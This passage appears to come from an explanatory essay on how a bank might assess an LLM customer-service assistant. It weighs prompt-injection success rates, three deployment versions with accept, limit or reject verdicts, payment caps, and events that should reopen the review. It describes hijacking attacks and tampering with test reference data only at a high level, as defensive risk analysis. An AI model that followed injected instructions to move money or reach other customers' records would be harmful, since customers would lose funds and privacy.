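A success rate above 2% is possible. In *The Prompt Injection Problem*, manveerc reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with all its safeguards on. Attacks on the model while it was using a computer succeeded 8% of the time at the first attempt and 50% with unlimited attempts. The bank can't apply these figures to its own deployment, because they come from a different, closed model doing a different job. But they show that a success rate for single attempts can greatly understate the risk from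 repeated ones.

Drafting looks like the safest option, but staff would need about 417 hours a day to read 50,000 drafts at 30 seconds each. At €30 an hour, that would cost around €4.6 million a year, far too much if the only purpose is to reduce an expected loss of €41,000. Staff would also catch ordinary mistakes, but it makes more sense to reserve their reading for messages about fraud, illness or a death in the family.

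A daily cap on payments to new payees might be better value. If the payment system limited the assistant to €50,000 a day in such payments, the bad weekend would cost at most €100,000 instead of €4 million, though some legitimate payments would be delayed.

### Three versions, three verdicts

The assessor would **accept** the version that drafts replies for staff to send, perhaps starting with one department, because staff read every reply and the assistant can't act on an account. The verdict would change if staff stopped reading carefully. If they let through 40% of the planted fakes instead of the 10% used in the calculation, the bank would have to reduce their workload or restrict the subjects that the assistant covers.

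For the version that replies to customers directly, the decision is **accept with limits**. It can access only the logged-in customer's records, and it can freeze a card or open a dispute only after the customer confirms. For payments, it sends customers to the ordinary payment page. Staff handle the sensitive subjects. The bank starts with 1% of messages, or 500 a day, in line with the six agencies' advice to increase an agent's access and autonomy in phases. The approval names a responsible manager and expires after six months.

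Good results from the first phase and from testing by a determined outsider would justify letting the assistant handle more messages, but would not automatically justify giving it more tools. If an attack reached another customer's records, the bank should switch the assistant back to drafting at once, because a check outside the model would have failed.

The assessor rejects the version that sends payments by itself. The expected loss is high and seldom recoverable, and the benefit is small because customers can already make payments in the app. A narrower tool could change the decision. If the payment system allowed transfers only between a customer's own accounts, a hijacker could cause nuisance and perhaps overdraft fees, but couldn't steal the money directly.

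The six agencies might object to the second verdict too. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a customer's bank records are sensitive. Their advice isn't binding, and the same document recommends controls for high-impact actions, which suggests they expect some organisations to go further. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out initial controls for assistants that search private documents, including checking access before the search and keeping logs. The limited version can be justified on that basis, but the assessor should record that it departs from the agencies' advice and why. A cautious bank could reasonably stop at drafting.

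### What should reopen the case?

*Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends treating any change as a new, security-relevant release. Repeating the whole assessment after every corrected typo would be impractical, so the bank can record every change but repeat only the work that the change affects. After a change, some grade 3 evidence usually drops to grade 2 because it describes a slightly different system from the one now in use.

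| Event | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Provenance and safety tuning | Hash checks, then hijacking and refusal tests |
| Further fine-tuning | Safety tuning, and what the weights may reveal | The same safety tests before and after, plus a search for memorised records |
| A new tool | The list of actions and the loss calculation | Permission checks, and attacks aimed at that tool |
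| A new class of data, such as medical letters | Data handling and the legal basis | The search for copies, access rules and deletion periods |
| A research pilot going live | Nearly everything | The full assessment |

The last event is easy to miss because the software may not change. Four analysts might test the assistant on invented messages for three months, and then a manager who likes the results might ask to connect it to real accounts. The pilot shows that the assistant can be useful, but its clean record is very weak evidence of how the assistant will cope with fraudsters.

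The bank should also repeat the assessment when researchers publish an attack on its version of the model, and on a fixed date even if nothing seems to have changed. In its supply chain guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends periodic tests because both the model and the methods for testing it can change. It also warns organisations to protect the reference data they compare results with, because tampering with that data could make a damaged model look normal.

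### Can such a review keep up with new models?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2. If a review takes ten weeks, the model could be out of date before the bank approves it. Institutions do fall behind, as American bank regulators did when they took 15 years to replace their guidance on model risk.

A bank doesn't need the newest model to explain a card payment, and most of the security review carries over to the next version. Suppose the first review takes ten weeks, with eight spent on the boundary, tools, data paths and controls. New weights don't change any of those by themselves, so the bank could approve a replacement in about two weeks, or faster if it has automated its tests. The OCC also accepts that suitable practices vary with a bank's risks and a model's purpose, which would allow a shorter review for a drafting tool than for one with access to accounts.

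The objection is much stronger when the new version fixes a serious flaw. Waiting two weeks leaves customers exposed to a known attack, while switching immediately exposes them to any faults in the new version. The bank can reduce both risks by disabling the assistant's tools and having staff send its drafts until the tests are finished. Replies will be slower for those two weeks, so the bank should make sure beforehand that it has enough staff.
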